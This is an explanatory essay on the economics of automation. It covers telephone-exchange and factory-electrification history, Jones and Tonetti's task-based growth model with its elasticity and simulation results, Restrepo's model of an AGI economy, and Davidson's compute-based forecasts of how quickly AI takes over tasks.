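Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such connections can block automation. A firm has several activities, and each involves a task of its own and a task they all share, such as connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the cost of an activity by α/2, where α here measures the saving from automating both. Doing the two tasks in the same way, both by hand or both by machine, lowers the cost by a further β (which here has nothing to do with the automated share). The cost of an activity is then:

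- 1 − β if people do both tasks;
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the shared task;
- 1 − α − β if machines do both.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the shared task makes the firm worse off, even if the machine is free. The firm keeps its workers until it can afford to automate everything. In Jones and Tonetti's adoption condition, by contrast, a firm compares a machine with a worker on one task at a time, as if the choice didn't affect its other tasks.

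AT&T still needed many operators after it automated. Its engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators, but the number fell by nearly half in cities of up to 100,000 people. The company kept operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and those who remained were older on average. Total telephone employment fell by about 30 per cent, although the company hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

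Most telephone operators were young women, and operating had been one of their most common jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that automation did not reduce overall employment among later groups of young women, because secretarial and service jobs grew. But women who already worked as operators were more likely to have lower-paid jobs or no job ten years later.

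### Were the machines simply not good enough?

Poor machines and high prices, rather than the need to reorganize work, can explain some of these delays and explain most of the delay with steam. Devine notes that manufacturers moved from water to steam power without changing their factories much, and Crafts attributes the slow spread of steam to the high cost of running early engines.

The 90-year automation of telephone exchanges is also weaker evidence that reorganization causes delay than its length suggests. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic equipment neither saved much money nor gave better service. The machines did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. During those first 30 years, the machines improved and other work was reorganized, so the effects of the two cannot be cleanly separated.

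To explain the following 60 years, Feigenbaum and Gross emphasize the size of local markets. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. Manual service therefore became much harder to run as a city grew. Automation saved the most in the largest cities and, as with the reaper, offered little to small users. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. American regulation is a less likely explanation, because state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia took even longer to replace their operators after a similar start.

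Electric motors were also poor and expensive at first. Before 1885, most had less than one horsepower, and steam remained cheaper for large factories for some time afterwards. Electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914–17. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, finds that firms that electrified raised their productivity and output compared with firms that did not. It links delays in adoption to the development of power transmission and financial markets. Some firms benefited before the 1920s, and others may have waited because they could not get electricity or pay for the equipment.

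But the price of electricity explains when firms bought motors better than why the productivity gains came so late. By 1919, electric motors made up more than half of the capacity for driving machinery, yet manufacturing productivity had grown slowly for decades. This lag is the best evidence that reorganization mattered. Cost still played a part, because giving each machine its own motor, known as unit drive, often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group.

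### What if there is no time to reorganize?

Manufacturers had decades to rebuild their factories around the electric motor. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* argues that firms may not have this time with AI. It considers the period between when AI could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and when it could readily do all of them. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so AI that can do a fifth of them is hard to use unless the firm reorganizes the rest, which typically takes decades. If AI goes from 20 to 100 per cent in a few years, most firms will not have finished reorganizing before AI can do the whole job.

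Without reorganization, the partly automated stage could be brief. AI that is useful for part of a job would have to fit into the work as it already is, and such AI might be only slightly easier to develop than AI that can replace the worker entirely. Davidson says that the lack of reorganization reduces this difference in difficulty but does not eliminate it.

The telephone exchange shows why this is plausible. A machine that could understand a spoken request, look up the number, time the call and write the ticket could have replaced an operator without dials, new directories or lessons for the public. But such a replacement may bring limited gains. Manufacturers could swap a steam engine for an electric motor with little disruption, but they gained little until they changed the factory. AI that takes over existing jobs without changing them could likewise spread quickly but leave much of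 the potential gain for later.

Davidson's argument also depends on AI improving quickly for other reasons, so that firms lack time to reorganize and the partly automated stage shortens further. If AI improves slowly, firms can rebuild their work around each advance, and that stage could last for decades.

Davidson also expects a delay between AI becoming capable of tasks and firms using it for them. If AI systems do what people intend, his rough guess is that AI will take about 3 years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about 10 years to go from being used for 20 per cent of economic tasks to being used for more than 95 per cent. He attributes the difference to the usual delays in adopting technology, resistance from workers and organizations, and caution about handing over decisions. Ten years would still be fast compared with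 the telephone network's switch to dial service. AT&T made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switching for more than a decade when it installed its first dial telephones, yet it took about 20 years to bring dial service to 60 per cent of its network.

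## How much can output rise while some tasks still need people?

Even if every firm adopted AI the day it became available, the tasks AI could not do would limit the gain in output. How much output can rise then depends mainly on how much people now spend on the tasks AI takes over, and on σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

### Baumol's cost disease

Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving activities take up a growing share of spending, slows growth. Suppose an economy spends half of its income on manufactured goods, where productivity grows by 5 per cent a year, and half on care, where it grows by 0.5 per cent (the numbers are invented). Total output grows by 2.75 per cent a year at first. Care workers and factory workers earn similar wages, so care becomes more expensive relative to goods.

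After about 50 years, goods cost a tenth as much relative to care as they did at the start. If σ were 1, people would buy ten times as many goods for each unit of care and would still spend half their income on each. If σ is 0.3, they buy only twice as many. Goods then make up 17 per cent of spending, and growth has fallen to about 1.2 per cent a year, even though factories are improving as fast as ever. In the long run, growth approaches the care sector's rate of 0.5 per cent a year.

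The name "disease" is misleading in one respect, because people in this economy can afford more goods and more care every year. The problem is that further progress in manufacturing adds less and less.

### Making some tasks infinitely productive

Jones and Tonetti take this to its limit and ask what would happen if AI made some tasks infinitely productive. They divide all tasks into two groups, so that output Y satisfies

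Y^r = a·U^r + b·V^r, with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

V is the amount of work in the tasks AI takes over, U is the amount in the other tasks, and a and b are weights. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so V^r shrinks to zero as V becomes infinite. In a competitive market, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the right-hand side. If the tasks AI takes over have a cost share of s, the term for the other tasks is therefore (1 − s)·Y^r. Only that term is left afterwards, so the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^r = (1 − s)·Y^r, which gives

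Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With two tasks of equal cost and σ = ½, output doubles. This is the earlier example, in which an infinitely fast reaper raised output from 5 to 10.

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3, 2 per cent if it is 0.5 and 6 per cent if it is 0.75. Jones tells audiences that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer". Jones's general rule, that an infinite amount of a task raises output by that task's share of output, holds only when the share is small and σ is near 0.5.

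Jones and Tonetti count anything a remote worker with a computer could do as cognitive work, and they assume it earns half of all labour income, or about a third of output. With σ at 0.3, they put the gain in output from infinite productivity in this work at 18 per cent, though their formula gives 19 per cent. The gain would be 50 per cent if σ were 0.5 and 238 per cent if it were 0.75. At 0.9, output would be 38 times as high, and at 1 or above it would be infinite.

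### What if the workers move?

The formula leaves the amount of all other work unchanged, so it assumes that the people who used to do cognitive work now produce nothing. It also keeps the capital stock fixed. Jones and Tonetti present the exercise as a warm-up and do not calculate the effect of relaxing these assumptions, but the calculation is easy with their production function.

The table gives the results of that additional arithmetic, with output as a multiple of its old level. The assumptions are that capital, cognitive labour and other labour each receive a third of income, and that all workers earn the same wage. This means there are as many cognitive workers as other workers, so if all the cognitive workers move to the remaining tasks, the number of people doing those tasks doubles.

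| What adjusts | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Workers move to the remaining tasks | 1.13 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| Workers move, and capital grows in step with output | 2.16 | 2.69 | 4.00 |

With σ at 0.3, moving the workers raises the gain from 19 to 48 per cent. If capital then grows in proportion to output, output reaches about 2.7 times its old level. Doubling the number of people on each remaining task would by itself double output, and having fewer scarce tasks multiplies it by a further 1.35. The choice of σ also matters less in the last row, where everything adjusts. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the gain there by about three fifths, compared with about nine tenths when nothing adjusts.

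Wages would fall sharply before they rose. While capital is fixed, twice as many people do the remaining tasks but machines do no more of theirs, so machine work becomes the bottleneck. With σ at 0.3, capital would receive 83 per cent of income and the wage would fall to 37 per cent of its old level. Once capital had grown 2.7-fold, its share would return to a third and wages would be 2.7 times their original level. The fall would probably be smaller in practice, because employers could give some machine tasks back to workers once wages had dropped.

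These larger gains assume that a former accountant is as good at wiring a building or nursing a patient as the people who already do it. Retraining would take years, and some people would never be as productive in their new work. The calculation also assumes that AI uses no capital, but AI needs chips, buildings and electricity.

Other omissions lead the formula to understate the gains. The 2 per cent figure for software covers only what people spend on software now. If much better software let robots drive trucks or stock shelves, s would include those tasks too and be much larger than 2 per cent. AI could also speed up research, which would eventually make people and machines better at the remaining tasks. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of having unlimited amounts of what software does today, but a poor one to the full effect of AI that can write any program.

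### Is σ really below 1?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti base their figure of 0.3 on a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022). They also cite more recent estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021) and 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025). All of these are below 1, but the range is wide. With nothing else adjusting, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 19 per cent at 0.3 and by 158 per cent at 0.7.

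These estimates are only upper limits on σ, which could be much lower. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, σ between tasks is only 0.3, yet capital's share of income settles at a constant level however much capital people accumulate, as it would if the elasticity between capital and labour were 1.

Computers provide a more direct test. Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Computers' share of income has also fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, which fits a σ below 1. The share rose in the late 1990s, when computing was also getting cheaper, perhaps because firms were giving computers new tasks faster than prices were falling. These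 facts are good evidence that cheap computing alone does not overcome the limits set by other tasks, but they come from a single technology.

Substitution may become easier when people redesign production. On a farm in 1900, more reaping could not make up for a lack of binding and shocking, because farmers could not leave loose stalks in the field until the threshing machine arrived. The combine made binding and shocking unnecessary. Someone who estimated σ from farms with binders would have been right that both tasks were essential, but only to that way of harvesting. Similarly, if factories made buildings in sections with the wiring already inside, builders would need fewer electricians on site, even if no robot could do an electrician's job.

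Jones and Tonetti can include such changes without raising σ, because their framework treats the combine as a new procedure for old tasks and so counts it as automation. This describes the past consistently but makes forecasting harder, because anyone listing the tasks that AI cannot do would also have to ask which of those tasks redesign could eliminate. However, firms had decades to reorganize their work around computers, and the computer share of income still fell. Redesign can remove particular bottlenecks, but the record of computing gives little reason to expect it to raise σ to 1 across the whole economy.

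The elasticity between labour and AI may also fall over time. *AI and Scale* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models computer vision, where a firm pays a fixed cost to train a system and a smaller cost each time it uses it. As with the reaper, the fixed cost makes AI more attractive to large users. In the paper's projections, the elasticity starts above 1 and later drops below it, so labour's share of income falls at first and then recovers. A model with a constant elasticity would not produce this reversal.

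### Work that an economy can grow without

In a formula with σ below 1, every task is essential, from growing food to playing professional football. Restrepo (2025) drops this assumption in *We Won’t be Missed*. The chapter examines what would happen in the long run if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, with enough computing power, can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls.

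Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount or the value of that work. Possible examples are producing energy, delivering goods, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount and the value of that work stay bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

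This definition of a bottleneck is broader than the one used so far. If σ is above 1, an economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of some task, but Restrepo would still call the task a bottleneck because each unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Work counts as supplementary only if it is easier to do without than this. For example, concerts would be supplementary if people valued each one at a fixed quantity of other goods however rich they became. A shortage of musicians would then neither stop growth nor make concerts endlessly more expensive.

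Restrepo concludes that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too. If AI did only some of this work and people did the rest, AI's part would expand as computing power grew, while the people's part stayed the same size. Each hour of human work would become more valuable, until it was worth using computing power for that work too. This would happen however much computing power the work required, as long as the amount was finite.

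After that, output grows at the same rate as computing power, if there is no other technical progress. People can still earn wages, but no employer will pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If it takes $50 of computing to do what a nurse does in an hour, the nurse's hourly wage cannot exceed $50. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as output grows. Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, because workers could always produce among themselves as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if workers need land or other scarce resources that AI owners can outbid them for.

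These conclusions assume that computing power grows without limit and that a finite amount of it can replace any kind of work. Restrepo applies this even to therapy, where he argues that a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best therapists could make up for the missing human contact. That may be true for patients who want to get better, but the argument is less convincing for sports fans who want to watch people compete, since no amount of computing power turns a machine into a person. If no finite amount of computing power can replace some kinds of work, it matters greatly whether that work is supplementary.

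Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks such as walking or handling objects are often harder for machines than mathematics or chess. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows that if computing power can never replace people in some essential physical task, labour keeps a positive share of income for ever. The proof assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work is exactly 1, which fixes labour's share. With σ below 1, labour's share would rise towards 100 per cent, because physical work would become the only scarce input.

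The practical disagreement is over which tasks will remain with people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people will probably still comfort confused dementia patients at night, rewire renovated buildings, run kindergartens, negotiate delicate business deals and play professional sports. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to their paper, predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It accepts that people may keep some of the others, such as sports, but argues that these would not hold back growth. Such tasks are close to what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

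σ would still matter once the weak links were no longer human labour, although the post argues otherwise. The post's own example of a remaining limit is energy. If energy or materials grew slowly, σ would determine how much they held back output, just as it does with human work. But a shortage of workers would no longer slow growth or raise wages.

### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three possible futures according to what happens to the tasks still done by people.

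If some essential tasks always need people, output has a ceiling that rises only as people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where nobody can ever automate 5 per cent of tasks. Making the other 95 per cent infinitely productive multiplies output by 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 if σ is 0.3. This again assumes that the number of people on the remaining tasks stays the same.

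Their estimates for 2023 are that 81 per cent of tasks were automated and that capital received 42 per cent of income. From that starting point, output per person could rise to about 8.5 times its 2023 level if 5 per cent of tasks always needed people and everyone moved to those tasks. The limit would be about 3.2 times if 10 per cent of tasks always needed people, and about 85 times if 1 per cent did. These figures assume that σ is 0.3 and that people are equally good at all the tasks they still do. Output could therefore rise greatly despite a permanent weak link, but growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve. Capital's share of income would fall towards zero, since machine work would be almost free.

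If machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive in Jones and Tonetti's model, because people invest part of output in machines that better ideas keep improving. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so in his model output grows steadily when computing power does. Automating every task removes the limit that human work sets on output, but growth explodes only if extra output can make computing power or other capital grow ever faster.

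The remaining possibility is that the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If the automation rate stays constant, growth levels off, as in the earlier model. If growth speeds up automation, for example by funding more research, the automation rate can keep rising. Jones and Tonetti have constructed examples of this second case in which growth is explosive and others in which it remains finite.

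All three cases can fit the same US data on automation and capital shares since 1950. They differ in how well machines could ever do the hardest tasks to automate, and the historical record contains no information about that because people still do those tasks.

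## How much past growth came from automation, and where would the same process lead?

Data on past automation can still help us estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far and how quickly growth would change if the process continued. Jones and Tonetti estimate both, and have revised their numbers several times. They published the latest version in November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The account below comes from their March 2026 draft, whose title page carries a warning that the numbers may change.

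### Why does the gain come after the switch?

In the earlier threshing example, the farmer's whole gain comes after he switches, because on the day of the switch the worker and the machine both cost 11.7 cents a bushel. Suppose the machine then improves by 4.1 per cent a year, while a worker would have improved by 0.5 per cent. After 20 years, with wages and machine prices unchanged, threshing costs 5.2 cents a bushel by machine and would have cost 10.6 cents by hand.

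Jones and Tonetti show that the same is true of TFP in the whole economy. When a task passes to machines, the immediate effect on TFP is proportional to the cost of doing the task with labour minus the cost of doing it with capital. Firms switch when these costs are equal, so the effect is zero. What remains is

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap.

The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. The baseline is the rate at which people improve, plus any change in productivity that affects all tasks equally. Automation matters because it applies the faster improvement of machines to more of the economy.

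This result holds only if automation is smooth. If a machine is much cheaper than a worker when it first becomes available, the firm gains immediately. For example, an AI system might be able to do a task at a tenth of the worker's cost on the day of its release.

How much growth comes from automation therefore depends on how long one keeps counting the gains after a task is automated. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms contribute very little if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, but almost everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

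### Moravec's paradox and the speed of machines

Nobody has directly measured how fast machines and people improve at each task, so Jones and Tonetti infer it from labour-augmenting productivity, which they calculate from output per worker and labour's share of income. That productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year in US private business. Automation would have contributed about 2.4 per cent a year if newly automated tasks used an average amount of labour.

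Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves a baseline of −0.1 per cent. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35, so the gap was about 1.3/0.35, or 3.6 points a year using unrounded figures.

The gap is a minimum and the baseline is a maximum, because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. For example, if 100 people do 50 tasks, the next task to be automated employs at least two people under this assumption.

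They base this assumption on Moravec's paradox, which Hans Moravec described in 1988. It suggests that machines are usually best at the tasks people are worst at. Evolution improved human walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years, but did not prepare people for chess or complex mathematics. When σ is below 1, the tasks people are worst at also take up the most labour, because the economy still needs them and each worker gets little done. If machines are best at these tasks, they will take over tasks with high labour costs first.

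Jones and Tonetti have not tested this assumption, though they say future research could. Moravec's paradox is a general tendency and may not hold for every kind of machine that firms have adopted since 1950. If newly automated tasks had used only half as much labour as the average, automation's contribution to labour-augmenting productivity would have been half as large, the same effect on the estimates as halving x.

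A baseline near zero leaves little room for people to have become better at their work, but it excludes gains from education and computers. Official statistics already count rising education as an increase in labour input, and improvements in computers as improvements in machines. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

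### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

To measure automation's contribution over a longer period, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms gave machines no new tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines and people keep improving at their actual rates, but machines do only the one-third of tasks they did in 1950.

In this imaginary economy, machines become extremely productive at those tasks, and what they make becomes very cheap. The capital share falls almost to zero by 2023, when in reality it was 42 per cent. Further improvements in machines then barely raise output, because they affect only a tiny part of total costs. The loss of TFP growth each year is

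(actual capital share − capital share without new automation) × gap.

This loss averages 1.0 percentage point a year, out of actual TFP growth of 1.2 per cent. Using unrounded figures, it is at least 87 per cent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023.

The table gives the results by sector. The baseline is the highest value consistent with the data, and the last two columns give the lowest.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Baseline, % a year | Gap, points a year | TFP growth lost |
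|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

The computer sector has the largest gap but loses the smallest share of its growth because its baseline is high. The losses since 1987 are smaller partly because they have had less time to build up. Agriculture loses less than private business as a whole because its capital share is higher and its gap is smaller.

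Jones and Tonetti's calculation of the 87 per cent figure keeps every rate of improvement unchanged, so it does not estimate what would have happened if a government had banned further automation in 1950. Under a ban, inventors would have had less reason to improve machines that nobody could use for new tasks, and might have worked on making people more productive instead. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted in this way.

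### How much do the assumptions matter?

For private business, Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation with other values of σ and with x halved.

| Assumption | Highest baseline, % a year | Lowest gap, points a year | Lowest share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, x halved | 1.1 | 0.1 | not given |

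A loss of more than 100 per cent means that TFP would have fallen without new automation. This happens when σ is 0.5, because the baseline is so negative.

Halving x lowers the formula's minimum for lost growth to less than 5 per cent, although Jones and Tonetti do not report this figure. Automation could still have contributed much more, but the method would no longer show that it did. A higher σ partly makes up for a lower x. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and still find a loss of at least 45 per cent with x halved.

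Smaller errors in x matter less, because each reduction of 0.1 percentage points in x lowers the minimum gap by about 0.4 points. If x were 1.3 per cent, as in the earlier hypothetical correction for tasks that did not exist in 1950, the gap would still be at least 2 points. Moderate errors in ChatGPT's estimates of the automated shares would therefore invalidate the figure of 87 per cent, but not the finding that machines improved faster than people.

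### Automation leads to ideas, and ideas to automation

In the second half of the paper, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines much better at their tasks and people slightly better at theirs. As machines improve relative to people, it becomes profitable to use them for more tasks. Output grows faster, research spending grows with it, and the additional ideas lead to further automation.

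The stock of ideas, Q, follows the earlier equation for semi-endogenous growth, with φ at −2 and research spending R in place of the number of researchers:

dQ/dt = q·R·Q^(−2),

where q is a constant. If the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate.

In the main simulation, 1 per cent more ideas makes machines 4.1 per cent more productive and people 0.5 per cent more productive. Ideas grow by 1 per cent a year at the start, so machine productivity initially grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity, matching the historical gap. The 0.5 per cent for people is a guess, which Jones and Tonetti chose to fit the low baseline in the data.

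The model also needs an order in which tasks become suitable for machines. Jones and Tonetti choose the curve that best fits the automated share and the capital share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. They then run each simulation for all three long-run cases. In the baseline case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. In another, 3 per cent of tasks always need people.

In the model, research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy and has no separate list of tasks, so automation helps research and production equally. The simulations therefore do not show what would happen if AI automated research much earlier than nursing or construction.

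### Two simulated futures

If automation continues as it has in US private business, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant 2 per cent growth. All three runs look almost the same for about 75 years, although one ends in explosive growth and another in growth of about 0.5 per cent. In the first 50 years, people could not tell from the growth rate which path the economy was on.

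Part of this acceleration may not come from faster automation. If people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and the baseline is −0.1 per cent, productivity common to all tasks must have been falling by 0.6 per cent a year, for example because resources were increasingly misallocated. Jones and Tonetti assume that this decline slowly fades. That would eventually add about 0.6 percentage points to growth, more than the whole rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent.

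In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer sector, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is nearly 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

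Both simulations start in 2020, so growth in the second is already about twice its historical average in that year. If the break with the past starts later, all the dates come later too. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect the actual transition to combine elements of both.

### The index of increasing returns

Whether growth eventually explodes in the baseline run depends on an index called Φ, which measures how much additional output an initial increase in output generates through research. Suppose total output is permanently 1 per cent above its previous path. Research spending also rises by 1 per cent, but the stock of ideas eventually rises by only a third of 1 per cent because ideas become harder to find. In the first simulation, 1 per cent more ideas eventually raises output per person by about 2.9 per cent, including the effects of further automation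 and investment. The initial 1 per cent increase in output therefore produces a further 0.95 per cent, so Φ is 0.95.

That 0.95 per cent produces another 0.90 per cent, and so on. The rounds get smaller, and together with the original 1 per cent they eventually add up to about 20 per cent. In the second simulation, Φ is 2.06, so an extra 1 per cent produces 2.06 per cent, which produces 4.2 per cent, and growth explodes.

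With the numbers in the first simulation,

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × s/(1 − s)),

where s is the capital share in the long run. The two numbers in the brackets are the effects of ideas on people and on machines, and the third reflects how much harder ideas become to find. A larger capital share raises Φ because better machines then affect more of the economy and people reinvest more of the gains in machines.

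The capital share settles at just over 36 per cent in this simulation, which gives a Φ of 0.95. Φ would reach 1 if the share settled at about 38 per cent, and would be about 1.16 at the actual 2023 share of 42 per cent. In the baseline run, the conclusion that continuing the past does not lead to explosive growth therefore depends on a difference of about two percentage points in the capital share.

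When Φ is below 1, growth per person approaches

Φ·n/(1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. With n at 1 per cent and Φ at 0.95, this is 19 per cent a year. Small changes in Φ matter greatly here too, since a value of 0.90 would give 9 per cent.

An economy growing at 2 per cent takes a very long time to approach 19 per cent. Once the capital share has settled, the equations imply that the growth rate itself rises each year by a proportion of

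n + 3·(Φ − 1)·g_Q,

where g_Q is the growth rate of ideas. If n and g_Q are both 1 per cent and Φ is 0.95, the growth rate rises by 0.85 per cent of its own level. Growth of 2 per cent becomes 2.017 per cent the next year. With Φ at 2.06, the growth rate rises by 4.2 per cent of its level, so growth of 4.2 per cent becomes about 4.4 per cent. The rise then gets larger each year as ideas grow faster.

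The transition is slow when Φ is close to 1. More ideas raise output and research spending, but they also make the next idea harder to find. At this value of Φ, the additional research is almost exactly enough to offset the additional difficulty, so population growth is nearly the only thing that makes growth accelerate. If the population stopped growing and Φ stayed at 0.95, economic growth would slowly fade towards zero.

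Jones and Tonetti calculate that a simplified economy with Φ at 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2 per cent would still take 23 years to reach infinite income. In their full simulation, it takes almost 40 years, a delay they attribute to the tasks that still need people.

### How have the numbers changed?

The January 2026 slides used a σ of 0.5 and gave a minimum gap of 6.2 points for private business and a Φ of 1.40. With these values, continuing the past pattern led to explosive growth, but only after about 178 years by the same simplified calculation. The January draft projected income in 2060 at 19 per cent above the old trend, compared with 13 per cent in the March draft. In that draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT to estimate x the key "weak link" in their results.

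The choice of σ explains much of the change in Φ. At the start of the simulations, Φ is roughly the sum of the rate at which people improve and x/(1 − σ), divided by the growth rate of total output. If people improve by 0.5 per cent, x is 1.7 per cent and output grows by 3 per cent, this formula gives 1.3 when σ is 0.5 and about 1.0 when σ is 0.3.

*Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February 2026, reports that automation accounted for "around half" of past growth. That is closer to the March results for motor vehicles, retail and software than to the 87 per cent for private business as a whole.

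Later figures suggest that σ has fallen again, to 0.2. Bayesian Investor gives this value in a July 2026 post. It also matches a result from Conversable Economist. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of all inputs, would raise output by 19 per cent. With the March data, a σ of 0.2 would lower the minimum gap to about 2.8 points.

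Failures also reduce output more when σ is lower. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports two results from the paper for tasks worth 1 per cent of output. Making them ten times as productive raises total output by less than 1 per cent, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68 per cent at first. The formula for combining tasks gives the same loss when σ is 0.2 and nobody can move workers or machines to the failing tasks, and a loss of 39 per cent when σ is 0.3. An economy that depends on automated tasks could therefore lose far more from a breakdown than it gains from an improvement of the same size.

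The simulations of the future also changed between the March draft and Jones's slides from May 2026. If all machines improve like computers, growth now reaches 13 per cent by 2040, up from nearly 10 per cent. If the past continues, the forecast changes much less, with income in 2060 now 15 per cent above the old trend instead of 13 per cent.

In *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) writes that growth could eventually exceed 5 per cent a year if AI automates almost all of the weak links. According to an author's note, he would be on leave from Stanford from 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, which had approached him after he finished the article. He began that job after the January and March drafts of his paper with Tonetti and before the November version.

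## How do compute-based models forecast the automation of work?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines take over tasks as they improve relative to people. Some models built for AI replace this general stock of machines with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. The effective compute used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and so limits the automated share, β. The effective compute available for running trained systems determines how much work they can do on each task.

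Compute-based models forecast automation by forecasting spending on chips and progress in hardware and algorithms, for which there are data. But they also require a conversion from compute to tasks automated, which is largely guesswork.

### From compute to tasks

In 2023, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which starts with an estimate of the computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median estimate is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) using 2020 algorithms. The largest training run when he wrote had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson took his range of estimates from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that relied partly on comparisons with the human brain.

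He then assumes that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times less effective compute, or 10^32 FLOP. He thinks the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100 million times, because the evidence is weak and conflicting.

GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which implies a gap of about 100,000 times. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a 10 per cent larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Extrapolating this to a brain ten times as large gives 120 more points, and an AI model ten times as large might need 100 times as much training compute. But the gap could exceed 100,000 times if AI can learn some tasks from exercises lasting seconds and must practise others on projects lasting months.

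Davidson notes that the brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale. AI may do a fifth of human tasks early, because it never tires and can memorize huge amounts, while remaining poor at the rest. That would widen the gap between automating a fifth of tasks and automating all of them.

The model interpolates between 20 and 100 per cent. If the share of cognitive tasks AI could do rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, which is a simplification, it would be 40 per cent at 10^33 FLOP, 60 per cent at 10^34 and 80 per cent at 10^35. If effective compute grew 5 times a year, AI would become able to do another 14 per cent of cognitive tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses automated only 0.4 per cent of all tasks a year between 2000 and 2023.

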